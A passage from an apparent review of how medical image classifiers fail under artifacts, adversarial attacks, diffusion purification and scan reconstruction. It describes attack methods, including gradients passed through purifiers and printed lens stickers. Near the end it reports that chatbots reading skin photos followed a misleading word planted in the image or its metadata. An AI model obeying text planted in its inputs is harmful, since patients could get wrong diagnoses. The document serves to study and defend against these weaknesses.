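Unlike random noise, ordinary changes such as a different lamp or a rotated camera alter all the pixels in a coordinated way, so their effects don't have to cancel. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* tested melanoma classifiers on images with changes in brightness and contrast, horizontal flips and rotations, none of them optimised to cause errors. In one test set, 16 of 101 lesions got inconsistent predictions. A single disagreement was enough for a lesion to count, so the chance that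 any one of these changes would alter the prediction is lower.

Attia and Mukherjee found something similar when they kept the lesion and replaced the surrounding skin with one of six artificial skin tones. The classifier that FGSM had reduced to 0.085 changed its answer in 19.8% of these tests. The edit itself may have caused some of those changes, because the automatic lesion outlines overlapped poorly with experts' outlines and may have cut off part of a lesion. Still, this rate is a much better guide to everyday reliability than the near-total failure under FGSM.

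Resistance to attacks doesn't guarantee reliability on real photographs either. Of Attia and Mukherjee's four classifiers, the one with the highest accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.001 (0.409) had the lowest accuracy on 100 real images of darker skin (0.630). The classifier with the highest accuracy on those images (0.820) had an accuracy of only 0.345 under the same attack. The bottom three classifiers are too close to rank on so few images, but using the FGSM results to choose a classifier for patients with darker skin would have meant passing over the best one.

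## Cleaning images with diffusion models and retraining classifiers

A developer whose classifier fails on altered images can clean each image before classification or retrain the classifier to handle altered images correctly. Diffusion models can clean the images and can also generate altered ones for retraining.

### Adding noise and removing it again

Purification takes a suspect image, mixes in noise up to some step t, runs the denoising steps back to zero and passes the result to the classifier. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* describes DiffPure, which works this way, as the standard diffusion defence for images. If an attack has added a pattern δ to the image x, the noisy version is

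x_t = √ᾱ_t (x + δ) + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε

The added noise is much stronger than the attacker's pattern, which remains in the image but is slightly fainter. The denoising network was trained on ordinary images, so when it rebuilds the detail covered by the noise, it tends to produce ordinary detail instead of the pattern. It can also replace a faint sign of disease with ordinary detail.

Ankile, Midgley and Weisshaar (2023), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested purification on PatchCamelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue, half of which show cancer that has spread there. They trained a diffusion model on about 30,000 of the images. They then attacked the classifier with PGD, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. These are the accuracies on 1,000 test images:

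| Defence | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 6% |
| Noise without denoising | 66% | 58% |
| Adversarial training (a different network design) | 70% | 57% |
| Diffusion purification | Close to 87% | 75% |

The purifier used 40 of 1,000 noise steps. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, 40 steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14 to pixel values between −1 and 1, roughly nine times the largest change the attack could make. With much less noise, the attack still worked. Accuracy was similar over a wide range that included 100 steps but fell beyond 200, where the standard deviation would be about 0.58. Ankile and colleagues chose 40 steps over 100 to save time.

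That wide range is encouraging, but overall accuracy can hide the loss of small signs of disease. A PatchCamelyon image counts as cancer if even one pixel of tumour lies in its central 32 × 32 pixels, and the researchers' example shows that purification altered some tissue details. With far more noise, Ilanchezian and colleagues' diffusion model tended to remove retinal lesions by itself. If a purifier removed an early tumour, the classifier would miss it even if it read the cleaned image correctly. Reporting sensitivity on purified but unattacked images would reveal the problem.

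Wang, Li and Shen (2022), in *Reversing Skin Cancer Adversarial Examples by Multiscale Diffusive and Denoising Aggregation Mechanism*, built a defence for skin classifiers that is light enough for mobile devices. Despite its title, it uses no trained diffusion model, because the researchers considered that too slow. Their program makes copies of the photograph at a quarter, half, one and two times its size. In each round it adds a little noise to every copy, removes noise with a fixed formula, and averages each copy with its neighbours in size. The formula finds the image x′ that minimises

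Σ [ |x′_{i+1,j} − x′_{i,j}| + |x′_{i,j+1} − x′_{i,j}| + (γ/2)(x′_{i,j} − x_{i,j})² ]

The first two terms penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which smooths the image, and the third keeps it close to the noisy version x.

Without the defence, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of an eight-disease classifier on ISIC 2019 images from 82.0% to zero. With it, accuracy was 64.3% when the attack could change each pixel value by 2 levels and 53.6% when it could change each by 6. A classifier that called every image a mole would do nearly as well as the second figure, because about 51% of ISIC 2019 images show moles.

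Cleaning also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs, to 69.1% with the settings for the weaker attack and 65.7% with those for the stronger one. A clinic that can't identify attacked photographs has to clean them all. Against the weaker attack, this would lower accuracy by 12.9 percentage points on unaltered photographs and raise it by 64.3 on attacked ones. Cleaning would therefore improve overall accuracy only if attackers had altered more than about one photograph in six.

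Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of noise. More noise gave better protection but lowered accuracy on unaltered images. They chose an amount that kept this accuracy above 65%, which they consider comparable to doctors' accuracy on this task.

### Attackers who know about the cleaning

In both experiments, the attacker knew the classifier but apparently not the defence. Ankile and colleagues say they designed their attacks with full knowledge of the defence, but their printed formula maximises the classifier's loss without including the defence. Wang and colleagues also computed their attacks on the unprotected classifier.

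An informed attacker would treat the purifier P and the classifier f as one long network. Because P adds new random noise every time, the attacker averages the gradient over K draws of the noise:

g = (1/K) Σ_k ∇_x ℓ(f(P(x, ε_k)), y)

An attacker can pass gradients back through both the classifier and the diffusion model that cleans the image. Each step of the attack then changes the pixels in a direction that still harms the classifier after cleaning. The main obstacle is memory, since the gradient has to pass through every denoising step. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Kang and colleagues solved this by processing the denoising steps in segments, and attacks of this kind can break diffusion purification.

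*ADBM* (2024) describes earlier tests of DiffPure against informed attackers, who know about the cleaning, as insufficient. Its stronger test combines PGD with the full gradient and many noise draws, on small everyday images from CIFAR-10. An informed attacker can always use the uninformed attack, so the 75% accuracy for tissue and 64.3% for skin are best cases, and accuracy against an informed attacker could be much lower.

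Some defences deliberately block the gradient. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one that first blurs the image, using operations that stop the attacker's program from computing a gradient. This makes the usual attacks harder to run, but an attack like Wang and Cullina's needs only yes-or-no answers and doesn't use the classifier's gradient.

### Cleaning up after a diffusion attack

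Purification works when the attacker's pattern is unlike what the diffusion model would generate, so it may fail on changes that came from a diffusion model. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* reports that, for everyday photographs, purification had difficulty removing the changes when the attack used the same diffusion model as the purifier. The paper proposes blurring the image and then cleaning it with a different kind of diffusion model that increases resolution. This did about 10% better on average than an earlier purification method.

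The size of the altered area also affects how well added noise hides it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 easily hides a change of 0.02 in a single pixel. But if a diffusion attack brightens a patch of 32 × 32 pixels by 0.02, averaging over the patch reduces the noise to 0.14/32, or about 0.004, which is less than a quarter of the change. The denoising network can still detect the brighter patch, and it will probably keep it if ordinary images contain similar ones. Hiding the patch would take far more noise, which would also hide real signs of disease of the same size and contrast.

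Neither Ankile's nor Wang's group tested its defence against a diffusion attack, and Pal and colleagues didn't try a diffusion purifier on their attacked X-rays. The evidence that diffusion attacks survive cleaning therefore comes from theory and everyday photographs. A good medical test would clean the attacked X-rays with the Stable Diffusion model that made them and, separately, with a model trained only on X-rays. It would also clean the original X-rays as a control.

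### Correcting blurred and noisy photographs

Diffusion cleaning can also help with ordinary dataset shift, where there is no attacker. *Diffusion Model Driven Test-Time Image Adaptation for Robust Skin Lesion Classification* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) builds on DDA, a method that *Back to the Source* (2023) introduced for everyday photographs. To test their version, Hu, Yan and colleagues applied 14 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and brightness changes, at five strengths each. The resulting benchmarks are ISIC2019-C, with dermoscopic images of eight diseases, and Dermnet-C, with ordinary photographs of 23 skin conditions.

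Their program adds noise to the corrupted photograph and then denoises it with a model trained on clean images. After each denoising step, it also pulls the result towards the original photograph:

x_{t−1} ← x_{t−1} − w ∇ ‖φ(x_0) − φ(x̂_0)‖²

Here x_0 is the corrupted photograph, x̂_0 is the current estimate of the clean one, and w sets the strength of the pull. The function φ shrinks an image and enlarges it again, leaving only broad shapes and colours. The classifier then scores both the corrupted and the cleaned photograph, and the program keeps the answer with the higher confidence.

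| Images | Classifier | Uncorrupted | Corrupted | Cleaned with DDA | Cleaned with Hu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019-C | ResNet-50 | 66.5% | 55.3% | 56.2% | 56.7% |
| ISIC2019-C | Swin-T | 71.2% | 64.1% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| ISIC2019-C | ConvNeXt-T | 73.3% | 66.4% | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| Dermnet-C | ResNet-50 | 39.9% | 19.6% | 28.7% | 31.6% |
| Dermnet-C | Swin-T | 42.8% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 37.6% |
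| Dermnet-C | ConvNeXt-T | 46.4% | 38.7% | 41.5% | 43.3% |

The method recovered 59% to 74% of the lost accuracy on ordinary photographs but only 12% to 28% on dermoscopic images, where it beat DDA by less than one percentage point.

The pull towards the original was essential. On dermoscopic images corrupted with noise, Swin-T had an accuracy of 63.4% after cleaning with the pull and 31.8% after cleaning without it. Cleaning without the pull was worse than not cleaning at all, since Swin-T's accuracy on uncleaned images stayed above 50% for each kind of noise, even at the strongest setting.

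However, the pull also limits what the method can fix. At the strongest setting, cleaning raised Swin-T's accuracy on pixelated dermoscopic images from 61.5% to 70.4%, but it slightly lowered accuracy for five of the 14 corruptions. One of these was brightness, which the pull preserves along with the lesion's general shape. *GDA* (2024) notes a similar weakness in earlier work on everyday photographs, where diffusion cleaning mainly helped with noise. I expect cleaning to do little about colour balance either, though colour has a large effect on melanoma scores.

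Choosing the more confident answer protects against bad cleaning. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) explains that a diffusion purifier can make a classifier misread an unfamiliar image that it would otherwise have got right. But the rule would be dangerous under attack, because attacks can make classifiers confidently wrong. In an example from Ankile and colleagues, the classifier gave an attacked image of cancerous tissue a 0.9997 probability of being healthy, so its answer for a cleaned version could hardly have been more confident.

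In *Leveraging Diffusion Models for Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Fundus Image Classification*, Liu, Li and colleagues tried a similar method on retinal photographs. They trained each classifier on one collection and tested it on the others. Average accuracy rose from 52.6% to 56.0% for glaucoma and from 52.0% to 55.6% for grading diabetic retinopathy. Since the glaucoma task has only two possible answers, 56.0% is still poor. The method also alters each image to make the classifier more confident, which could reinforce a wrong initial prediction.

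Pathology laboratories stain tissue differently. *Test-Time Stain Adaptation with Diffusion Models for Histopathology Image Classification* (2024) uses diffusion to adapt images with unfamiliar stains. It reports better tumour classification than other diffusion methods that adapt images at test time.

### Smoothing, compression and adversarial training

Pal and colleagues tried simpler defences on X-rays. They blurred the attacked images slightly, saved them as JPEG files, or retrained the classifier on attacked images labelled with their original diagnoses. The table shows AUROCs for the 15-label task. Before any attack, the classifier's AUROC was 0.799.

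| Defence | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 0.536 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.458 |
| JPEG compression | 0.525 | 0.533 | 0.525 | 0.465 |
| Adversarial training, 50% attacked images | 0.568 | 0.577 | 0.575 | 0.494 |
| Adversarial training, 75% attacked images | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.536 |

Smoothing and compression, which both remove fine detail, did little against any of the attacks. Smoothing raised the AUROC by 0.014 under the diffusion attack and by 0.013 under FGSM, though removing fine detail might be expected to work better against pixel noise than against the smoother changes of a diffusion model.

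Adversarial training helped more, but even when 75% of the training images were attacked, it recovered only about a quarter of the AUROC lost to the diffusion attack. The resulting AUROC of 0.536 is barely better than chance. Pal and colleagues don't state whether they ran the attack again on the retrained classifier. If they reused images designed to fool the old classifier, the test was easier, and the AUROC under a new attack could be lower.

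They also don't report how the retrained classifier did on unaltered X-rays, so we don't know whether this training made it less accurate on them. In other studies, adversarial training lowered the balanced accuracy of Ilanchezian and colleagues' retinal classifier by 6.3 percentage points, and Ankile and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier scored 70% on unaltered tissue images, compared with 87% for their ordinary classifier, although the two networks had different designs. Ankile and colleagues tried seven designs for adversarial training, and six did no better than guessing.

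Retraining on diffusion-attacked X-rays may also mean training on wrong labels. The clinician's changed readings suggest that the attack may have altered the visible disease in some of the images. If it did, training on the original diagnoses would teach the classifier to ignore real signs of disease. A radiologist could remove such images first, but would have to read many X-rays to find them.

### Retraining against shortcuts

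Even without an attacker, a ruler in the image or an unfamiliar scanner can mislead a classifier. Researchers have tried to reduce classifiers' reliance on such cues by changing either the training images or the learned features. Sizikova and colleagues added simulated artifacts from OASIS to the training data, and Jin and colleagues repainted the surroundings of each lesion with MaskMedPaint. Bender, Delzer and colleagues trained on images generated to expose a classifier's shortcuts (*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, 2025). Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei instead removed information about artifacts from the learned features.

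| Method | Test | Before | After | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS images | Outlining lesions | – | Better on darker skin, no significant effect on lighter skin | No hand-drawn masks for the simulated images |
| MaskMedPaint | Skin lesions with the ruler pattern reversed, accuracy | 0.146 | 0.344 | Diagnoses, lesion masks and about 100 unlabelled images from the new setting |
| MaskMedPaint | X-rays from another hospital, AUROC | 0.490 | 0.546 | The same, with masks for the relevant part of the X-ray |
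| Counterexamples | Cancer in lymph node tissue, accuracy | 55.3% | 78.7% | A teacher to judge each generated image |
| Counterexamples | Type of ovarian follicle in rats, accuracy | 65.9% | 83.9% | The same |
| Unlearning | Lesions with ink, AUROC | 0.902 | 0.957 | An ink label for every training image |
| Unlearning | Lesions with rulers, AUROC | 0.831 | 0.958 | A ruler label for every training image |

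The gains aren't comparable with each other, because the tasks, measures and strengths of the shortcuts all differ.

For OASIS, Sizikova and colleagues replaced some of the 1,815 real training images with simulated ones. Simulated images with hair and rulers helped more on darker skin than additional real images did. The researchers suspect this is because the simulator's lesion outlines are more reliable than the hand-drawn ones. They didn't test diagnosis, so it is unknown whether the simulated artifacts would make a melanoma classifier less sensitive to rulers.

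MaskMedPaint first fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on the labelled training images, then on images from the new setting with the lesions painted out. Finally, it keeps the lesion in each training image and repaints everything around it in the new style. The mask is essential, because when Jin and colleagues generated whole images instead, the classifier still relied on rulers.

They tested it on an extreme shortcut, in which all 228 melanomas in the training data had rulers and none of the 811 benign lesions did. Even after the improvement in the table, accuracy on images with the reverse pattern was worse than guessing, and accuracy on images that followed the training pattern fell from 0.930 to 0.746. The two test groups were the same size, and accuracy over both together rose only from 0.538 to 0.545, so the classifier relied less on rulers but got hardly any better at recognising melanoma.

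One reason is that the repainting often left the rulers unchanged. It added rulers to only 39.3% of the benign lesions and removed them from 46.9% of the melanomas. Blacking out everything around the lesion, which needs no diffusion model, did about as well on the reversed images, with an accuracy of 0.385. A classifier trained on real images with a better mix of rulers reached 0.742 on the reversed images and 0.628 on the others. Jin and colleagues recommend collecting more varied real images where possible.

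Bender and colleagues choose generated images that the classifier gets wrong. A diffusion-based program alters a training image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher compares the two versions. If the feature that actually defines the class is unchanged, they add the new image to the training data with its original label. Pal and colleagues' adversarial training did not include this check that the label still applies.

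The shortcut in the lymph node images was the source hospital, which the classifier could recognise from the scanner or the staining. In the rat images, it was the size of the follicle. Adding diffusion-generated images without this search and check did not change accuracy on either task. A competing method did slightly better on lymph nodes, with 81.3%, but the researchers had given it perfect labels for the shortcut.

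The choice of generator mattered just as much. Accuracy on the lymph node images rose to 78.7% with SCE, the generator that Bender and colleagues prefer, but fell to 50.8% with FastDiME, which Weng and colleagues had used to add and remove chest drains.

The teacher is the main practical difficulty. In most of the experiments, the teacher was another network trained on data without the shortcut, but a developer with such data could train the classifier on it directly. Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher only on simple pictures of squares, where this worked well. A pathologist acting as the teacher would have to judge perhaps thousands of image pairs, some with subtle differences.

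Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei leave the images alone. Their network has a shared part that turns the image into features, a branch that predicts melanoma from those features and a second branch that predicts the artifact. The second branch tries to detect the ink or ruler, while the shared part learns to make that impossible. In one version, leaving out a smaller term, the shared part minimises

L = L_melanoma − μ L_artifact

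where each L is the cross-entropy of one branch and μ sets how strongly the network should forget the artifact.

This could also remove useful information. If ink is more common on melanomas, any feature that predicts melanoma also helps predict ink, so a large μ could push the network to discard signs of the disease. There was no evidence of this on the same lesions without artifacts, where every retrained classifier had an AUROC above 0.99. But these lesions came from Winkler and colleagues' ink experiment and were very easy for the classifiers to label, so harder lesions would be a better test.

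The best method depended on the artifact. The one that raised the AUROC to 0.957 with ink reached only 0.874 with rulers. Bissoto and colleagues had earlier tried to remove seven artifacts at once and concluded that the technique wasn't ready. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei suggest that some of the seven branches may have interfered with each other.

They also had to label ink and rulers in 35,574 training images. They found the ink automatically by its colour and checked the results by hand, but labelled the rulers entirely by hand. People without medical training can do this labelling fairly quickly, but only for artifacts that someone already suspects. They also tried unlearning the type of camera, using image size as a stand-in. With one network design, this raised the AUROC on a separate collection of ordinary photographs from 0.768 to 0.857, but with a different design it lowered the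 AUROC from 0.704 to 0.617.

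## What these failures mean for clinical use

Neither cleaning nor retraining makes a classifier safe on every altered image, so it matters which alterations a clinic is likely to see. In routine care, photographs can contain ink, rulers or distorted colours, and reconstruction software can add or remove detail in a scan. Most of the evidence on how these alterations affect classifiers comes from experiments. Someone could also tamper with an image on purpose, but the evidence on tampering seems to come only from experiments.

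### Photographs from clinics and phones

Many photographs in clinical archives show rulers, dark corners or ink marks, so classifiers used in clinics must receive images like these too. No one seems to have counted the patients who got a wrong result because of these artifacts.

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* covers the first 1,230 lesions that reached specialist clinics after an AI assessment. The software had a high sensitivity for skin cancer, but it gave dermatologists the correct final diagnosis in only 28.6% of cases. One suggested reason is that clinic photographs are worse than the training images. Another is that the software is deliberately cautious and may report melanoma even when it assigns a much higher probability to a harmless mole. The 28.6% figure therefore doesn't measure harm, and nobody knows how many of the incorrect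 diagnoses are due to image quality.

Researchers at Bangor University (2026) found that phones' automatic processing and compression can shift colours and erase fine detail in the photographs that patients send to doctors. In earlier work on remote consultations, members of the team had found cases in which doctors mistook a malignant lesion for a benign one. Although these were doctors' errors, a classifier would receive the same altered file.

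Processing that makes a picture look better can also leave a classifier doing worse than clinicians. *Assessment of image quality on the diagnostic performance of clinicians* (Oloruntoba, Asghari-Jafarabadi and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 dermatology clinicians with a neural network on 101 lesions. Each lesion appeared in a low-quality image, a high-quality image and a version with high dynamic range (HDR) conversion, which phones use to even out light and shade. In telling benign from malignant lesions, the network did about as well as the clinicians on the high-quality images but worse than they did on the other two kinds. The clinicians also did best on the plain high-quality images.

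Some products reject unsuitable photographs. HealthDay reports on a study of DERM+, a system for smartphones with a dermoscopic lens. The study had images of 1,074 lesions, and 992 images passed the suitability check. If there was one image per lesion, about 8% failed. Patients whose images fail need a new photograph or a doctor, and accuracy figures from the accepted images don't apply to them. A check for blur also wouldn't reject a sharp photograph of a lesion with ink around it.

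### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a classifier assesses 10,000 lesions, 2% of them melanomas, and detects 95% of the melanomas. The table compares the specificities that Winkler and colleagues measured with and without surgical ink.

| | Specificity 84.1% | Specificity 45.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged | 190 | 190 |
| Melanomas missed | 10 | 10 |
| Benign lesions flagged | about 1,560 | about 5,310 |
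| Share of alarms that are melanoma | 10.9% | 3.5% |

The last row is the positive predictive value:

PPV = s₁π / [s₁π + (1 − s₂)(1 − π)]

where s₁ is sensitivity, s₂ is specificity and π is the share of lesions that are melanomas. Because π is small, the benign lesions dominate the denominator. The clinic would go from about eight false alarms for every melanoma it finds to 28. Each one costs a patient some worry and an appointment, and perhaps a biopsy.

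This calculation assumes that every photograph contains ink. If only a fraction q do, there would be about 3,750 × q extra false alarms. Wegley and colleagues found ink in 2.5% of ISIC 2019 images, which would mean about 94. A clinic whose staff mark every lesion before photographing it could get nearly all 3,750. That clinic's problem would not be visible in an average over many clinics, but its staff could easily fix it by photographing lesions before marking them.

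Artifacts that lower the melanoma score are more dangerous than those that raise it, because they can cause a classifier to miss cancers. The drop in sensitivity that Nauta and colleagues measured with pasted patches would raise the number of missed melanomas from 23 to 162 out of 200.

### Scans that software has filled in

An MRI scanner can finish sooner by collecting fewer measurements, and a CT scanner can use less radiation. Both changes make the image worse, but software can then improve it using patterns from other patients' scans. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 80 software devices of this kind cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Many of them may not use diffusion models, but the basic risk is the same.

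A result called the data processing inequality explains the risk. If D is the patient's disease, m the scanner's measurements and r the image reconstructed from them, then

I(D; r) ≤ I(D; m)

where I is the information that one quantity carries about another. If the scanner recorded no trace of a small tumour, no software can recover it from that scan. The software can only draw what patients with similar measurements usually have there. It can still help a classifier, because a network trained on clean images may not make good use of the information in a noisy one.

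In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the FDA (2025) define a hallucination as a plausible error. A streak across a CT scan isn't one, because a radiologist recognises it as a scanner fault. The paper includes a CT image in which software turned one loop of bowel into two. The mistake is clear only next to a full-quality reference image, which a hospital wouldn't have if it had relied on the faster or lower-dose scan.

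Even strong software makes such errors. According to *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, many of the best entries in the second fastMRI challenge, a competition in reconstructing MRI scans, produced hallucinations that didn't show up in their SSIM scores. Some of these hallucinations made abnormal structures look normal. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) describes an attack that causes such errors.

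The effect on a second AI system that analyzes the resulting images varies a lot. van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, simulated faster scans by discarding three quarters or seven eighths of the measurements. They rebuilt the images with a simple formula or a U-Net, a common network that is not a diffusion model. They then applied a cancer detector trained on full scans to the images of 306 patients.

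| Scan | Reconstruction | SSIM | Detection score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | – | – | 1.58 |
| Four times faster | Simple formula | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| Four times faster | U-Net | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Eight times faster | Simple formula | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Eight times faster | U-Net | 0.67 | 1.12 |

The detection score is part of the area under a curve that plots the share of lesions found against false positives per patient. At both speeds, the U-Net clearly improved the SSIM, but its effect on the detection score was not a statistically significant improvement. Most of the damage therefore came from the missing measurements. The U-Net made the images look better without making them much more useful, which is a hazard because readers can at least see that a blurred image is degraded.

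The detector's per-patient specificity fell from 0.75 on full scans to 0.54 on reconstructed scans taken four times faster, while its sensitivity stayed at 0.84. In one example, the detector flagged a lesion that wasn't in the full scan, and in another it missed a real one. A radiologist who compared 30 pairs of scans agreed only weakly with the detector about which scans had changed (kappa was 0.2 at the lower speed and 0.4 at the higher one, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Some of the detector's errors may therefore come from changes that a radiologist wouldn't notice or care about.

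Wohlrapp and colleagues got a much more reassuring result. They added simulated noise to chest X-rays, reconstructed them with a U-Net, a GAN or a diffusion model, and ran a classifier for 12 findings on the reconstructed images. The classifier's average AUROC varied by only about 1% across noise levels. Performance was slightly worse for subtler findings such as lung lesions, where the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.77.

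The averages hid some changes in the gaps between groups of patients, measured as the largest difference between groups in sensitivity or false positive rate. Among 36 combinations of finding and reconstruction method, the gap between men and women grew significantly in eight and shrank significantly in none. The gap between age groups grew in four and shrank in eight. Some changes were as large as five percentage points. The two generative methods, the diffusion model and the GAN, shifted these gaps slightly less than the U-Net did.

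The two studies differ in body part, type of scan, kind of damage and task, so it's hard to say why one classifier suffered and the other didn't. The size of the abnormality probably matters, because a large effusion stays visible through a lot of noise, while detecting a small prostate tumour may depend on fine detail that a faster scan leaves out. Studies of lung CT fit this explanation. *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology* reports that deep learning reconstruction improved nodule detection at very low doses but was limited for small nodules. Chen, Liu and Yang, in *Evaluating the impact of deep learning‐based image denoising on low‐dose CT*, found that denoising made the risk category more accurate for solid nodules, but fainter, partly solid ones remained prone to errors.

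Conventional scan settings can also affect detection systems. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading*, scanned a model of a chest with artificial nodules and tested four commercial detection systems on the scans. At the lowest dose, one system's specificity fell by 0.23. A hospital that switches to generative reconstruction should compare the new method with its previous settings, which may also have caused errors.

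There is less evidence for diffusion models. *Diffusion Autoencoder for Unsupervised Artifact Restoration in Handheld Fundus Images* (2026) reports that restoring eye photographs from handheld cameras raised a classifier's accuracy in grading diabetic retinopathy above the 77.1% achieved without restoration. *Diffusion models for medical image reconstruction* notes that few studies had assessed the clinical impact of such images. In one that did, radiologists rated breast MRI scans made at twice the normal speed as almost indistinguishable from the originals in 99% of cases. That is a good result, but scans that look the same may still lead to different diagnoses.

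Developers can search for invented structures if they have reference scans. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, move a small window across the restored image and the reference together. At each position they compute the correlation between the two patches, one band of spatial frequencies at a time:

FRC(q) = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² Σ|F₂|²)

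F₁ and F₂ are the Fourier transforms of the patches, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and the sums run over all frequencies in band q. Faithful patches agree down to fairly fine detail, beyond which noise dominates. If the agreement ends at a coarser level of detail than a preset limit, the program flags the patch for an expert to check. Small errors are easier to catch patch by patch than with SSIM.

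### Camera stickers and forged images

In 2025, Junsei Oda and Kazuhiro Takemoto showed that an attacker can fool a skin cancer app without touching its code. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, they trained their own classifiers on a public set of 10,000 skin lesion images, printed faint dots on transparent stickers, and put the stickers over the cameras of phones running three apps. The attack succeeded on 50% to 80% of melanoma images, depending on the app. Images of benign moles were less affected.

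A dot on the lens is much too close to be in focus, so in the photograph it becomes a faint patch with soft edges:

x′ = (1 − a) ⊙ x + a ⊙ c

where a is the dot's opacity at each pixel and c is its colour. Saving the photograph as an ordinary file would probably leave such a patch intact, unlike the tiniest FGSM changes. The same sticker also stays on for every photograph, so the attacker can't fit the pattern to one lesion. That makes a success rate of 50% or more quite impressive. Anyone can attach a sticker, though designing the pattern takes skill.

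Possible motives include insurance fraud and sabotage by a competitor, but these are hypothetical. For an ordinary user, a scratched lens or a cheap protective film is a more likely problem. The success rates don't apply to scratches or ordinary films, because neither has a pattern optimised to cause errors. Photographs through a plain transparent sticker would show how much of the effect comes from the sticker material rather than the pattern.

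Forging the whole image is another option. In *Leveraging Vision Attention Transformers for Detection of Artificially Synthesized Dermoscopic Lesion Deepfakes*, Sharafudeen, Andrew J. and Vinod Chandra S. S. (2023) generated fake dermoscopic images with a GAN and trained networks to recognise them. They also cite Mirsky and colleagues, who added or removed lung nodules in CT scans, and report that over 90% of clinicians missed the changes.

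Sharafudeen and colleagues' best detector had an accuracy of 97.18%, but if fakes are rare, most of the images it flags would be real. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images are fake and the detector is wrong on 2.82% of both real and fake ones. It would flag nearly all 10 fakes along with about 280 real images. It might also do worse on fakes from a diffusion model, since it learned from the output of a single GAN.

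A digital signature added by the camera would deal with forgery more directly, because any later change to the file would invalidate it. It wouldn't help against a sticker, which alters the light before the camera records the image.

### General-purpose models that read skin images

Patients and doctors can now upload a photograph of a mole to a chatbot. In April 2026, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested three vision-language models, which take both images and text, through their ordinary websites. They used ISIC images of 26 moles and 26 invasive melanomas, all diagnosed by tissue examination, and asked each model about every image three times.

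| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy with a misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.2% | 61.5% | 65.4% | 0% to 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 15.4% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 38.5% | 76.9% | 0% to 1.9% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro called most lesions benign and missed 22 of the 26 melanomas. The percentages are imprecise because there were so few images. Newer models may do better, but none of the three models tested was close to safe for ruling out melanoma.

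For the last column, the researchers added one word to each case, "benign" for melanomas and "malign" for moles. They put it in small letters in a corner of the image, in the file's metadata, or in both. Accuracy fell almost to zero, so the models must have followed the word. If it had only confused them, accuracy would have stayed near 50%. Their answers also became more consistent, and their stated confidence hardly changed, so a user could not detect the failure from either.

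This attack was a worst case because the attacker always knew the true diagnosis. Still, a screenshot from a medical record could easily contain an earlier doctor's mistaken label. Text in a photograph is an artifact, much like a ruler, except that the model can read it. Software can strip the metadata before the model receives the file, but removing text from the image is harder.

A model built for medicine may still invent answers. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports that on Med-HALT, a test of written medical questions, the median hallucination-free rate was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for medical ones. Because the questions are written, these results don't show which kind of model reads skin images better.

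### What a doctor's review can catch

A dermatologist who examines the lesion independently can dismiss a false alarm caused by ink. This kind of review works less well for an invented structure in a scan, because the doctor is looking at the same wrong image the classifier received. To catch the error, the doctor would need an earlier scan, a different type of scan or a repeat at full quality. A doctor who looks only at the image won't see a misleading word in the metadata.

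Review also fails when the doctor never sees the case. Suppose the classifier in the earlier example does triage, and doctors see only the lesions it flags. With a specificity of 84.1%, it would clear 8,252 lesions, 10 of them melanomas. If the clinic checked a random 500 of these, it would expect to find 0.6 melanomas, so it could easily find none and not learn that the classifier had missed any. Tracking later cancer diagnoses would work better, but it takes much longer.

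If specificity fell to 45.8%, doctors would have about 5,500 flagged lesions to examine instead of 1,750. They would correct most of the false alarms but have less time for each patient. After seeing dozens of harmless lesions for every melanoma, they might dismiss the alarms too quickly.

Doctors also tend to trust wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

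| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

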